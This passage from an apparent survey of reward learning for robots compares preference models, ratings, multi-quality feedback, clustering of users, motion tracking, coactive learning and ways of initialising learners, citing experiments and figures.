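The choice of preference model affects what a learner can infer from preferences. If we add 2 points to the reward for every step in this example, the partial returns of two equally long clips rise by the same amount, so the predicted preferences stay the same. But the robot now gains a point per step and does best by never reaching its goal. Knox and colleagues prove that a learner can always recover a reward that leads to the right best policies from unlimited preferences generated by regret, but not always from those generated by partial return.

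The researchers recruited workers online to compare clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The workers first learned what each event cost in dollars and drove the van themselves. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. The regret model typically assigned people's actual answers a probability of about 57% (average loss 0.57), compared with 54% for partial return (0.62) and 50% for guessing (0.69). Even when the difference in partial return was the same, people tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more.

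The difference in fit is modest, but it mattered when data were scarce. With small sets of preferences, rewards learned with the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the partial return model, though both always did with large sets. The team had collected a second batch of preferences solely to help the partial return model, so the comparison was not biased against it. Without that batch, the partial return model led to policies worse than random driving.

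However, these people knew the true rewards and could see the whole map. A teacher watching an unfamiliar robot may not know what the best action would have been. *SP3O* (2026) raises this objection and proposes a model between the two, in which the teacher only needs to predict how the policy she is watching would continue.

If people judge by regret, a learner that assumes partial return will mistake an action's advantage under the best policy for its reward, because the two formulas have the same form. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. An advantage already takes the future into account, so a robot could pick the action with the highest score without planning ahead.

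Designers can avoid the dispute in some tasks. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that the two models predict the same preferences when both clips begin in the same state, run until the task ends and involve no chance. Comparisons between complete coffee trips meet these conditions, but people have to watch longer clips.

### Preferences compared with ratings

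A teacher could also rate each attempt on a scale. A rating requires only one attempt and indicates how good it was, but teachers may use the scale differently from one another or change their standards as they go.

*Interactive Robot Task Learning*, by Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, compared ratings with preferences in a study of 30 people with little experience of robots. Each person taught Pepper, a humanoid robot, to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Pepper always started from the same failed demonstration and tried random variations of it. Half the people rated every attempt from one to five stars, and the robot updated its movement after each batch of ten. The others chose the better of two attempts, and the robot adopted it immediately. Neither version used a reward model.

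With choices, the ball first landed in the cup after 19 attempts on average, compared with 36 with stars (p < 0.01). It went in on 30% of all attempts with choices and 18% with stars. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the experience or the robot.

The two learning algorithms were different, so one might have done better regardless of who was teaching. To check, the team replaced the people with cameras that measured how close the ball came to the cup, and ran each algorithm 30 times. This time the star algorithm hit the cup more often, 25% against 19%, and the average time to the first hit did not differ significantly. So the advantage of choices came from the people. Several people who gave stars said they had at first given top marks for getting close to the cup and later only for hits, while nobody who made choices reported changing strategy.

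People may also have found the choice algorithm easier to work with because it immediately did what they said, while nobody had told the others about the batches of ten. But choosing was not always easy. Three people said the movements were too similar, and six said they were unsure or found the difference hard to judge.

Christiano and colleagues found another, technical reason to prefer comparisons. On their simulated robots, a reward model trained to predict comparisons did much better than one trained to predict exact scores generated by a program, because the scores varied so much in size. In Atari games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than whether it was positive or negative, neither method was consistently better.

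### Asking in what respect a clip is better

A single overall preference combines several judgements. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that must put toast on a plate with a spatula. In one attempt it grabs the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. People find it hard to say which attempt is better overall, and their answers are noisy. In Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), people instead name the ways attempts can differ, such as speed or hygiene, and choose the better attempt for each.

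FPL trains one reward model for all of these qualities. The reward model is a vision-language model that takes a video and the name of a quality and scores the video on that quality. It is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The policy, a pretrained vision-language-action model, then learns to imitate past attempts, good and bad, with their scores written into its instruction. When the robot performs the task, the instruction specifies high scores. RECAP uses its single positive or negative marker in a similar way.

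The team tested FPL on a real robot arm, with human annotators and 20 attempts per method on each task. Both preference methods in the table trained the policy the same way. The team gave the single-preference method as many labels as FPL or, for the shorts, more annotation time.

| Task | Imitating demonstrations and successful attempts | One overall preference | FPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 65% | 77% | 94% |
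| Plating toast | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The design of the cube task favours FPL. The task had three bowls, and the qualities included which bowl the cube ended up in, so only the FPL policy could be told where to put it. Without that task, FPL's lead over imitation falls from 38 to 33 percentage points, which is still large.

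People wrote their own qualities only in the toast task, where they used 41 different labels across 295 pairs of attempts. The other three tasks used a list fixed in advance. The results are therefore stronger evidence for asking about several qualities than for letting people invent them. Annotators also gave labels about 1.85 times as fast as with single preferences, because they watched each pair of videos once and answered several questions about it.

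Keeping the scores separate lets the policy combine qualities that never appear together in the demonstrations. In a simulated task, the robot had to put a nut on the right one of two pegs. The demonstrations for the left peg included fast ones, but those for the right peg were all slow. FPL took 253 time steps on average to complete the task, compared with 392 for a policy trained on the same number of overall preferences.

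But in another simulated task, where the robot had to sort two objects in order, much of the benefit came from the policy training. The robot succeeded 84% of the time with FPL and 79% with single preferences, a difference within the margin of error. When FPL's scores were instead averaged and used to weight the imitation, the success rate fell to 18%.

FPL also does not determine how much each quality matters. A careful and a hasty coffee drinker would give identical answers about length and laptop exposure, since both can see that the wide detour is longer and keeps the cup away from the laptop. They differ only in how much extra length they would accept to protect the laptop, and FPL does not collect that preference. Because no path is best on both qualities, someone has to make this trade-off when setting the target scores. Torne and colleagues name the choice of target scores as a problem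 for future work.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the overall preference but ask for reasons. The teacher picks the better clip and ticks tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". One neural network predicts both her choice and her tags, using the loss

L = L_choice + 0.2 L_reasons + 0.001 L_size,

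where the last term discourages large or jumpy rewards. Predicting the tags pushes the network to pay attention to features such as clearance, which it might otherwise need many more comparisons to discover.

One study collected 350 human answers about a simulated vehicle driving off-road around obstacles, and added the reward learned from them to a hand-written one. The vehicle reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of test runs, compared with 67.5% for the hand-written reward alone. Because the learned reward used both people's preferences and their reasons, this comparison does not show how much the reasons contributed.

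### When teachers disagree

All the methods so far fit one reward to everyone's answers. Suppose half of a robot's users are careful and half are hasty, and the learner learns the average penalty for laptop exposure, which is 1.1. The robot then takes the wide detour for everyone. That suits the careful users, but the hasty users' cost is 1.6 when it could have been 1.2. Training a separate reward model for each person would avoid this, but few people will answer enough questions, and a manufacturer may have to test every policy before release.

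*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents PREC, a method that sorts users into a few groups. PREC first trains a network to predict how the robot's state will change, using everyone's clips but no labels, so errors in the labels cannot affect this stage. It then adds a small reward model for each group on top of that network. Training alternates between assigning each user to the group whose reward model best fits their labels and retraining each group's model, mainly on its own members' labels. Other users' labels get a small weight, which keeps the model for a group of two or three people from overfitting.

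The team tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 simulated users, each of which gave 50 or 100 labels. Each user scored a clip by its own weighting of three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency, and labelled the clip good if the score was above 0.5. These labels are ratings of single clips, although the team calls them preferences.

With two groups, PREC sorted users about as well as the best alternative, scoring 0.64 against 0.62 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well separated the groups' true priorities were. With five groups, it scored 0.54 against 0.27. The alternatives first estimated each user's tastes separately and then grouped the estimates, which works badly when each estimate is based on 50 labels. When the labels had no errors, sorting users into three or five groups gave higher average satisfaction on all four robots than one shared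 policy or 30 individual ones, and did better for the least satisfied 30% of users. This pattern largely held when the team corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

### How many of the teachers were people

Zhu and colleagues complain that most research on preferences in robotics generates the answers from a known reward, because human answers are expensive. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) make the same complaint about earlier benchmarks and cite a small experiment in which human and simulated labels often disagreed. The studies in this section show where researchers use simulated teachers, though they are not a representative sample.

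| Study | Labels from people | Labels from a program |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Contractors on most tasks; the researchers for the backflip and two robot tasks | Tests of active queries, scores and early questions |
| Knox and colleagues | 50 online workers | Tests on 100 other grids |
| Hindemith and colleagues | 30 untrained people | Camera measurements in the follow-up |
| Torne and colleagues | Annotators | – |
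| Nayak and colleagues | 350 annotated pairs | – |
| Kim and colleagues | – | 30 simulated users |

People supplied the labels for most of the main results, so the complaint does not undermine the basic idea. Yuan and colleagues also crowdsourced labels for 30 simulated tasks, and policies trained on those labels did about as well as policies trained on carefully designed rewards.

The complaint applies better to the tests researchers use to choose between methods. Christiano and colleagues tested active queries with a program for which no question is hard, so their results don't measure the burden on people. PREC's simulated users make several kinds of mistake, but each keeps the same standard throughout, unlike the people who gave Pepper star ratings. A user whose standard rises halfway through could end up in the wrong group.

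A program that always picks the clip with the higher reward can also make learning harder, because its choices reveal only the order of the clips and not how much better one is than another. A person's inconsistency can reveal this. If she chooses the wide detour over the straight path 95% of the time, but over the small detour only 60% of the time, the second difference matters less to her.

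## Reference trajectories as targets and as baselines

A reference trajectory is a given motion, such as a recording of a person walking or the path a robot has just proposed. Engineers can use it as a target, which the learner tries to reproduce, or as a baseline, which the teacher helps the learner improve on. The choice matters most when the learner finds a better motion than the reference, because any departure from a target counts as an error.

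### Tracking a recorded motion

Tracking suits tasks in which the motion itself is the goal. To train humanoid robots, researchers often adapt motion-capture recordings of people to the robot's body and reward the robot for matching them. The usual reward for one part of the body is

r = exp(−‖e‖² / σ²),

where e is the difference between the robot's position and the reference position at the same moment, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls. A perfect match earns 1.

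*Holosoma-Tracker* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used such rewards to train a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, on about 850 hours of public motion data. The term for body-part positions in general has a σ of 30 cm. A second term, with twice the weight and a σ of 10 cm, covers the wrists and a point above the torso.

| Distance from the reference | Reward with σ = 30 cm | Reward with σ = 10 cm |
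|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10 cm | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| 30 cm | 0.37 | 0.0001 |

With a small σ, the robot must track the reference precisely to earn much reward, but a robot that is far off gets almost no guidance, because moving from 40 cm away to 30 cm away barely changes the reward. Engineers therefore usually end a training attempt once the robot strays too far. *MimicKit* (2025), a software framework for motion imitation, reports that ending attempts early tends to make tracking better and more consistent.

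On four recorded motions, including a crouched walk and deep squats, the real robot's body stayed within 2.9 cm of the reference on average, measured relative to its pelvis. By the end, the robot was 1.15 m from its intended position because this version doesn't observe where it is in the room. A version that received its position from motion-capture cameras ended 6 cm off.

Drift matters less in teleoperation, where the reference is the live movement of an operator who can steer the robot back. Four operators using the first version succeeded in 73%, 77% and 85% of trials on three pick-and-place tasks. The best version of an earlier tracker, SONIC, was only one to three percentage points behind on each task.

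### Why strict tracking discourages improvement

Suppose the coffee teacher records the small detour as the reference, although she would prefer the wide one, which runs 20 cm outside it, ignoring the two ends. With σ at 30 cm, the wide detour earns a tracking reward of 0.64 instead of 1, so a learner with no other reward will stick to the small one. It will not speed up either, because the reward compares the robot's position with the reference position at the same moment. If the reference moves at half a metre per second, a robot half a second ahead is 25 cm off and earns 0.50.

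Engineers can add a reward for the task itself:

r = r_task + λ r_track.

For the careful teacher, the wide detour scores 0.6 better on the task and 0.36 worse on tracking, so the learner chooses it only if λ is below about 1.7. But an engineer who could specify the task reward that precisely would have less need for a reference.

Another option is to loosen the tracking. In adversarial imitation, a network learns to distinguish the learner's motion from the recorded motion, and the learner earns reward for motion the network can't tell apart from the recording. *MimicKit* reports that AMP, one such method, tracks individual clips poorly but can still reproduce their general behaviour. Task and imitation rewards can still clash, and *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework* (2026) warns that this can harm both the motion and task performance.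 *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) instead edits the reference, reducing the recording to a few key poses and changing some of them to give the robot variations to track.

The conflict is most obvious when the reference ends in failure. In *Track-and-Complete*, Idrees and Choi (2026) used six videos of people failing at tasks such as jumping onto a box. GPT-5 inferred what each person was trying to do, proposed task rewards, and estimated when the attempt began to go wrong. The learner tracks the motion until about that point, with the tracking weight λ starting at 0.5 and falling to zero just before the release time. The task reward applies throughout.

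On a simulated G1, these policies' success rates ranged from 42% for a backflip to 100% for kicking a football into a goal and for walking along a log. Policies trained on the task reward alone rarely fell, but they never completed any of the six tasks. Stopping tracking when the attempt started to look bad did not always work best. For the handstand, GPT-5 judged that this happened at 2.5 to 2.8 seconds, but stopping at about 6.7 seconds worked best. By then, tracking the reference had brought the robot upside down onto its hands, and it only had to hold the pose.

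### Coactive learning

A teacher who treats the reference as a baseline doesn't need to produce a good trajectory, only a better one. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, applied this idea, called coactive learning, to Baxter, a two-armed robot that moved groceries across a checkout. Each round has three steps:

1. The robot samples many trajectories for the scene in front of it and ranks them by its current estimate of the user's reward.
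2. The user accepts the top one or supplies a better one. She can go down the list on a screen and click the first trajectory that beats the top one, or she can move a point on the path by hand while Baxter's motors cancel the weight of its arm.
3. The robot changes its weights by the difference in features between the two trajectories, as it does after a push.

The robot infers only that the new trajectory is better than the one it proposed, so it avoids the coffee robot's earlier mistake of treating a nudge as a demonstration.

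Jain and his co-authors measure performance by average regret, which here means the reward the robot has lost per round by not choosing the best trajectory:

REG_T = (1/T) Σ [s\*(y\*_t) − s\*(y_t)].

Here s\* is the user's true score, y_t is the trajectory the robot proposes in round t, and y\*_t is the best one available. The guarantee assumes that the user's improved trajectory ȳ_t closes at least a fraction α of the gap on average:

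E[s\*(ȳ_t)] ≥ s\*(y_t) + α (s\*(y\*_t) − s\*(y_t)) − ξ_t,

where ξ_t is the shortfall in rounds when she doesn't manage this. When the careful teacher replaces the straight path, which costs her 3.0, with the small detour, which costs 2.2, she closes 0.8 of a gap of 1.4, so α is 0.57. The expected average regret is then at most of the order of

1/(α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σ ξ_t.

If there are no shortfalls, regret shrinks towards zero for any α above zero, at the same rate as with perfect demonstrations. Smaller improvements slow learning, since halving α quadruples the number of rounds the robot needs to reach the same bound. If the user's changes keep falling short by some average amount, the second term of the bound never shrinks to zero. The proof also requires the user's true score to be a weighted sum of the robot's features.

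If a learner treats every improved trajectory as the best possible one, successive improvements contradict each other. An experiment on 16 checkout tasks compared this approach with coactive learning. Scores measured how well each method's top three choices agreed with an expert's ratings of 1,300 trajectories, with 1 as a perfect score. Averaged over 20 rounds of feedback, coactive learning scored 0.83, while the method that treated every improvement as optimal scored 0.46, below the 0.57 for preferences coded by hand.

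Five people from outside the project then trained the real Baxter on ten tasks each, until they were satisfied. Each task took an average of 5.5 minutes, with about three clicks on the list and two adjustments of the arm. Users relied more on moving the arm when the task was hard. On a five-point scale, they rated their own results 3.8 on average and one another's 3.6, which is little evidence that the robot learned anything specific to each user. Nobody gave full demonstrations for comparison, so the study doesn't test whether improving a trajectory is easier than demonstrating one.

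### Saying what would be better

A teacher can also describe how to improve a trajectory without producing a better one. "Stay further from the pan" specifies a feature and a direction of change, relative to the trajectory she has just seen. FLEX, the method that edits a robot's features from spoken corrections, ignores words such as "further", but the method in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) is based on them.

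Their training data consist of pairs of trajectories, A and B, each with a phrase that describes how B differs from A. The phrase "move faster" fits whenever B is faster, whether or not anybody wants speed. One network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and a language model turns the phrase into a list of the same length, ψ. Training minimises

L = −log sigmoid(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)),

where the sigmoid function converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the phrase and the difference between the trajectories point in the same direction.

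Suppose each list had only two entries, distance from the pan and speed, with A at (0.2, 0.5) and B at (0.7, 0.4). If "further from the pan" is (1, 0), the product is 0.5, the sigmoid is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. If "faster" is (0, 1), the product is −0.1 and the loss is 0.74, so "further from the pan" is the better description. In the real system, the entries have no such labels. On new pairs in two simulated environments, the product had the right sign 85% and 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

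When a user comments on a trajectory, the robot adds ψ to φ. The sum represents an imaginary trajectory with the change she asked for, and the reward model learns to score it above the real one through the Bradley–Terry formula. The method also uses the fact that she could have commented on something else. If she mentioned the pan and not the speed, the change in distance probably matters more to her than a change in speed, so the imaginary trajectory should also score higher than those that other phrases would have produced. This inference could mislead the robot if she mentions whichever fault is easiest to describe.

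Ten people used the method to teach a real arm to take a spoon from a hook above a pan. Each answered 20 questions by typing comments on single trajectories and 20 by choosing between two trajectories. Half the group commented first. Every five questions, they rated the trajectory that the learned reward favoured, and these ratings were higher overall with comments (p < 0.05). Commenting also took 11% less time than choosing, even though people had to type, because they watched one trajectory per question instead of two. But only six of the ten found commenting convenient, compared with eight for choosing.

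The study's conditions suited the method because it had already learned phrases about speed, the pan and the spoon, exactly what participants were instructed to consider. It may not correctly interpret comments about objects missing from its training data. In the journal version of this work, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) leave vaguer remarks such as "Be careful around that stove" to future research.

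The robot can also skip the reward model and switch to the stored trajectory that best fits the latest comment. In simulation, the robot found better trajectories this way, but not the best ones. Because it ignores earlier comments, it can go back and forth between good but imperfect trajectories.

Hirota and colleagues also had the robot choose which trajectory to show based on the mutual information it expected to gain from the comment. Ten new participants gave this version slightly higher scores in a survey, but the difference in their ratings of the robot's behaviour was not significant. The robot showed 20 of only 32 trajectories, so a random selection would have included many of the same ones.

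### "More to the left"

The baseline can be as small as a single action. In *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), the teacher says how the robot should have changed its last action, for example by moving more to the left. A network learns from these corrections to predict a small change to any proposed action, and the robot applies the network repeatedly until the predicted change is close to zero. If each change is 20°, a heading 40° too far to the right takes about two changes to fix, even though the teacher never said how far off it was.

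The main use of the feedback is to guide exploration when rewards are rare. A simulated four-legged robot received 10 points for reaching a goal, lost 10 for a collision, and otherwise got nothing. Without guidance, it hardly learned. With guidance, the network adjusted the robot's actions in every second attempt for a limited period, and the robot learned from the results by ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the feedback influences what the robot tries and not its rewards, bad advice may waste time but doesn't change the goal.

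Learning this task took 350 to 500 pieces of relative feedback, or almost ten times as many ratings of actions as good or bad. It took only 50 to 100 demonstrated actions, probably because the simple strategy of heading for the goal worked well. In simulated billiards, relative feedback cut training by about a third and did at least as well as the same number of demonstrated shots. Programs supplied the feedback in these comparisons. The researchers then gave 500 answers themselves in under 40 minutes, and a real robot used the resulting policy to get through several obstacle courses with few collisions.

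The same feedback can adjust a finished policy if the policy is nearly right. When Schiavi and colleagues rotated the simulated robot's laser scanner by 15°, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 answers raised it to 82%. In a building very unlike the training environments, feedback did not help. Success was 68% without it, 65% with adjustments of up to 60°, and 61% with adjustments of any size. A route-planning program reached 93% when it could change the heading by any amount, so better actions existed, but they were too far from the robot's own for the method to learn them.

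### DemPref

A poor baseline does less harm if the learner can replace it. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, developed a version of DemPref that does this. The basic method starts with demonstrations and then asks for preferences, an order that the section on combining feedback returns to. From n demonstrations ξ₁ to ξₙ, the robot estimates

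P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ exp(β Σ w · Φ(ξᵢ)),

where the weights w have a total length of at most 1 and are all equally likely at the start.

This is the maximum-entropy model without its normalising term, Z(w). It favours weights that rate the demonstrations highly, even if they rate everything else highly too. With the coffee robot's raw features, a demonstration of the wide detour would suggest that the teacher likes long paths. Whether Z(w) can be left out therefore depends on how engineers define the features.

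The robot then generates pairs of trajectories, choosing those for which the teacher's answer should rule out the most remaining weights. In simulation, one demonstration and 10 questions brought the estimate as close to the true weights as 30 questions alone did in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in an arm-reaching task. Extra demonstrations did not always help. In the reaching task, where good demonstrations were hard to give, three worked less well than one because they pulled the estimate away from the true weights.

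Finding the best question is a hard optimisation problem, and the robot often finds only a poor solution. The Stanford AI Lab's account of the project shows a question in which neither trajectory was close to what the teacher wanted. People struggle to answer such questions consistently, and their answers can mislead the robot.

In Iterated Correction, the version with replacement, the robot keeps the demonstration and shows it beside two new trajectories. The teacher ranks all three, and her favourite becomes the reference for the next question, so every question should include at least one reasonable option.

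The probability that a teacher gives a particular ranking of three trajectories is the probability that she picks the first from all three, times the probability that she picks the second from the remaining two. Suppose the coffee teacher demonstrated the small detour, and the robot adds the straight path and the wide detour. With β at 2, a careful teacher ranks them wide, small, straight with probability 0.73 × 0.83 = 0.61, and a hasty one does so with probability 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09. If the robot initially considers the two types of teacher equally likely, this ranking raises its belief that she is careful to 0.87, whereas her first choice alone would have raised it to 0.79. The wide detour then replaces the small one as the reference.

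Palan and colleagues used simulated teachers to test replacement, using the worst and best of 100 generated demonstrations. The table shows how many questions the basic method needed to match what replacement achieved with 10.

| Task | Starting from a poor demonstration | Starting from a good demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Far more than 25 | About 20 |
| Lunar landing | About 20 | About 15 |

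Replacement helped more when the demonstration was poor. With a good demonstration, the gain on the lunar landing task was not statistically significant. The robot looks for trajectories that differ widely from one another, and it easily finds one that beats a poor demonstration. Any trajectory better than a good demonstration probably resembles that demonstration, so the robot is less likely to propose it. Ranking three trajectories also takes more work than choosing between two, so counting questions understates the effort replacement requires.

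The user study tested the basic method, without replacement. Fifteen people taught a real Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its arm low. They trained it once with inverse reinforcement learning from five demonstrations, and once with DemPref from one demonstration and 15 questions. The team chose these numbers so that a simulated teacher would do about equally well with both methods. Participants gave their demonstrations with a keyboard, and many found the arm hard to control. Afterwards they watched the robot perform in a changed layout.

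People judged the DemPref robot better at the task and said they would rather use DemPref for a similar one (p = 0.02 for both). The robots trained only on demonstrations did surprisingly badly and often did not try to reach the goal. Several had learned to avoid the block so strongly that they stayed away from the goal in a layout where the block was closer to the robot.

Yet participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), even though it spared them four demonstrations with an awkward keyboard. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or 11 minutes over 15 questions, and several people complained about the wait. One also found the questions "tricky to understand".

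## Starting an unskilled learner from an existing behaviour

A robot that starts with random actions gives its teacher little to judge, because any two early attempts may be about equally bad. Suppose β is 1 and two clips differ by 0.1 in reward. Under the choice model, the teacher picks the better clip with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.1), or 52.5%. If the learner had no idea which clip was better, her answer gives it about 0.002 bits of information on that question. If the clips differ by 2, she picks the better one 88% of the time, and her answer gives the learner about 0.47 bits.

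That is a difference of about 260 times. For a majority vote to identify the better clip 95% of the time, the learner would need about 1,080 independent answers about the flailing, but only three about the clearer pair. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) counted an hour of human effort as 750 answers. At that rate, a teacher would provide 1.4 bits an hour in the first case and about 355 in the second.

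These reward differences are invented, and a bigger difference is not always better, because the learner gains nothing from an answer it could already predict. But if the arm only flails and never lifts the cup, no clip shows it carrying the cup past the laptop, so even perfectly reliable answers can't teach it which route the teacher prefers.

An obvious remedy is to give the learner some starting behaviour before anyone judges it. This could help because people judge the clips more reliably, because the starting data contain information about the task, or because the learner can more easily maximise whatever reward it has. Most experiments can't show that people judge more reliably, because they use a simulated teacher. This teacher always picks the clip with the higher reward, however small the difference, so it judges flailing as easily as any other behaviour.

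### Imitation before preferences

Ibarz and his co-authors first trained the learner to imitate an expert game tester, using three to nine recorded episodes of each of nine Atari games. They then started the preference loop that Christiano and colleagues had used, with the first questions drawn from clips of the learner's play. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 of them collected before reinforcement learning began, and the shortest had 1,133. In most runs, a program gave the labels according to the true game score.

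With the same number of labels, adding demonstrations greatly improved results in four games. In two of them, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learner made no progress from preferences alone. In Q\*bert, the learner did better with demonstrations and 1,133 labels than with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough to improve results significantly.

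In most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference, and in Enduro, a driving game, they did harm. The learner scored about 1,600 points without demonstrations, but only about 1,200 with demonstrations and some automatic labels favouring them. The expert averaged 641. Throughout training, the learner kept the demonstrations in memory and was penalised for departing from the expert's actions. When the team phased out the penalty, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The experiment therefore did not isolate the effect of starting skill, because the demonstrations kept influencing the learner afterwards.

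The team automatically generated 1,000 extra labels for the reward model by pairing early clips of the learner with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better. These labels helped in the three games that were hardest to explore. In Private Eye, preferences seriously damaged the imitating learner's performance unless the team included them. In Breakout, the labels hurt performance because the expert had never used the game's best strategy, tunnelling through the wall and bouncing the ball behind it.

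Contractors replaced the program in some runs, but only for learners that already had demonstrations, so the study did not test whether imitation made the clips easier for people to judge. The contractors' labels usually worked about as well as the program's, but clearly worse in three games. The contractors got 5% to 10% of labels wrong, and some of their deliberate choices misled the learner. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, they marked down deaths, which the game's score does not penalise, and the learner became passive. They also favoured clips in which the learner seemed to explore in a particular direction, which trapped it in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that demonstrations guide exploration more consistently than people's preferences do.

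### Varied practice without a teacher

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, instead let the learner practise alone before the first question, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

r(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖,

where s_k is the k-th nearest of the states the learner has visited. If that neighbour is 2 units away, the learner earns 0.69, and if it is 0.5 units away, it earns −0.69. This practice has nothing to do with the task, so it need not make the learner any better at it. But after 10,000 steps the learner moves in more varied and coherent ways, and the first questions are about those movements.

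PEBBLE also keeps all the learner's past experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward model changes, so old attempts stay useful for training. To measure each part's contribution, the team used 1,400 labels from a program to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, repeating the training ten times for each version. Recalculating the rewards improved the results considerably. Adding practice made learning faster still and raised the final performance.

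This comparison changed the learner's starting point but kept the number of labels fixed, and the practice gave no information about what the teacher wanted. The gain could still have come from easier optimisation, since the learner also trains on its stored practice, but another result is some evidence against this. Lee and colleagues added the same practice to a version of Christiano's method that learns only from its latest attempts, and it also helped on the two-legged and four-legged walking tasks. That learner couldn't reuse the stored practice, so it must have benefited from more varied questions, a better initial policy or both.

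Lee and colleagues introduced practice partly because they thought random behaviour would be hard for people to judge. Their comparisons don't test this, because the program judged the pairs and none were difficult for it. Members of the team did teach some behaviours themselves, including a backflip that a one-legged robot learned from 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano's robot had needed 900. The two systems differ in much more than practice, though, and the teachers of both were researchers who knew their own system well.

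### Telling the learner that its flailing is bad

A teacher who watches a learner act at random mostly confirms that its behaviour is bad. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) avoid this with a method called SDP. They record 50,000 steps of random actions, label every step with the lowest reward the task allows, and train the reward model to predict that label. They then put the same data in the learner's memory and let it act and update its policy for a short time before the teacher is asked her first question. She is asked only about clips from after the recording, so she doesn't have to judge the recorded random actions.

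Many of the labels are slightly wrong. Random movements that keep the coffee cup away from the laptop are not the worst thing the arm could do, but they get the same label as movements above the laptop. Muslimani and Taylor found that the resulting bias was small in their tasks, where random actions earn close to the minimum reward. The label would be more misleading in a task where doing little is nearly right, such as holding a tray still.

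They added SDP to four preference-learning methods, including PEBBLE, and tested each method with and without it on nine simulated tasks, using the same number of program-generated labels. SDP significantly improved either learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and never made either significantly worse. They ran each version only five times per task, so the tests could have missed modest harm, but the 23 improvements are very unlikely to be due to chance.

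In three tests, SDP did about as well with poor data from a related task as with data from the target task. The related-task data came from partly trained policies that had reached 15% to 20% of the full score on another task with the same robot, such as standing instead of walking.

Muslimani and Taylor tested each step alone on a walking task, with numerical ratings as feedback. Training only the reward model on the bad data worked less well than the full method, as did updating only the learner. The benefit therefore seems to come from both the information in the labels and the change in the learner's behaviour or memory before feedback begins.

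Sixteen people then taught simulated learners to swing up a pendulum, or a pole attached to a cart. Each taught one learner with SDP and one with PEBBLE, giving 40 preferences per learner for the pendulum and 48 for the cart. On both tasks, SDP did significantly better than PEBBLE on at least one of the two measures. Twelve participants had a background in AI or machine learning, and the team picked tasks that needed few preferences. Even so, this evidence is stronger than most in the field. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on anyone other than the authors.

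### A rough reward plus a learned correction

The start can also be a rough reward function, which gives the learner something to pursue before the teacher has answered any questions. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, add a learned correction to it:

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a)).

The rough reward r₀ stays fixed. The correction r′ is a neural network with outputs between −1 and 1, and training fits their sum to the teacher's preferences.

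Suppose the coffee arm's rough reward penalises only path length. It scores the wide detour 0.6 below the straight path, so when β is 1, it predicts a preference for the detour with a probability of only 0.35. The correction only has to learn that the laptop matters, because the rough reward already penalises long paths. Once the correction favours the detour by more than 0.6, the total reward is higher for the detour than for the straight path.

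Engineers could instead train a reward model on demonstrations and then continue training the same model on preferences. On a simulated button-pressing task, this method got stuck at 20% success, whereas keeping the demonstration-based reward fixed and adding a correction to it reached 100%. The model that was trained further stopped learning because its gradients fell almost to zero when the training objective changed.

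The team compared three sources for the rough reward: a simple formula, code written by GPT-5, and a reward inferred from 50 demonstrations. All three did better than PEBBLE on most of the simulated tasks, and the advantage was large when the simulated teacher made mistakes. The table shows success rates on the button-pressing task.

| Source of the rough reward | Teacher errs mainly on close pairs | 10% of labels wrong | 15% of labels wrong |
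|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Formula | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Demonstrations | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The first column uses PEBBLE as the base method and the other two use a related method, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

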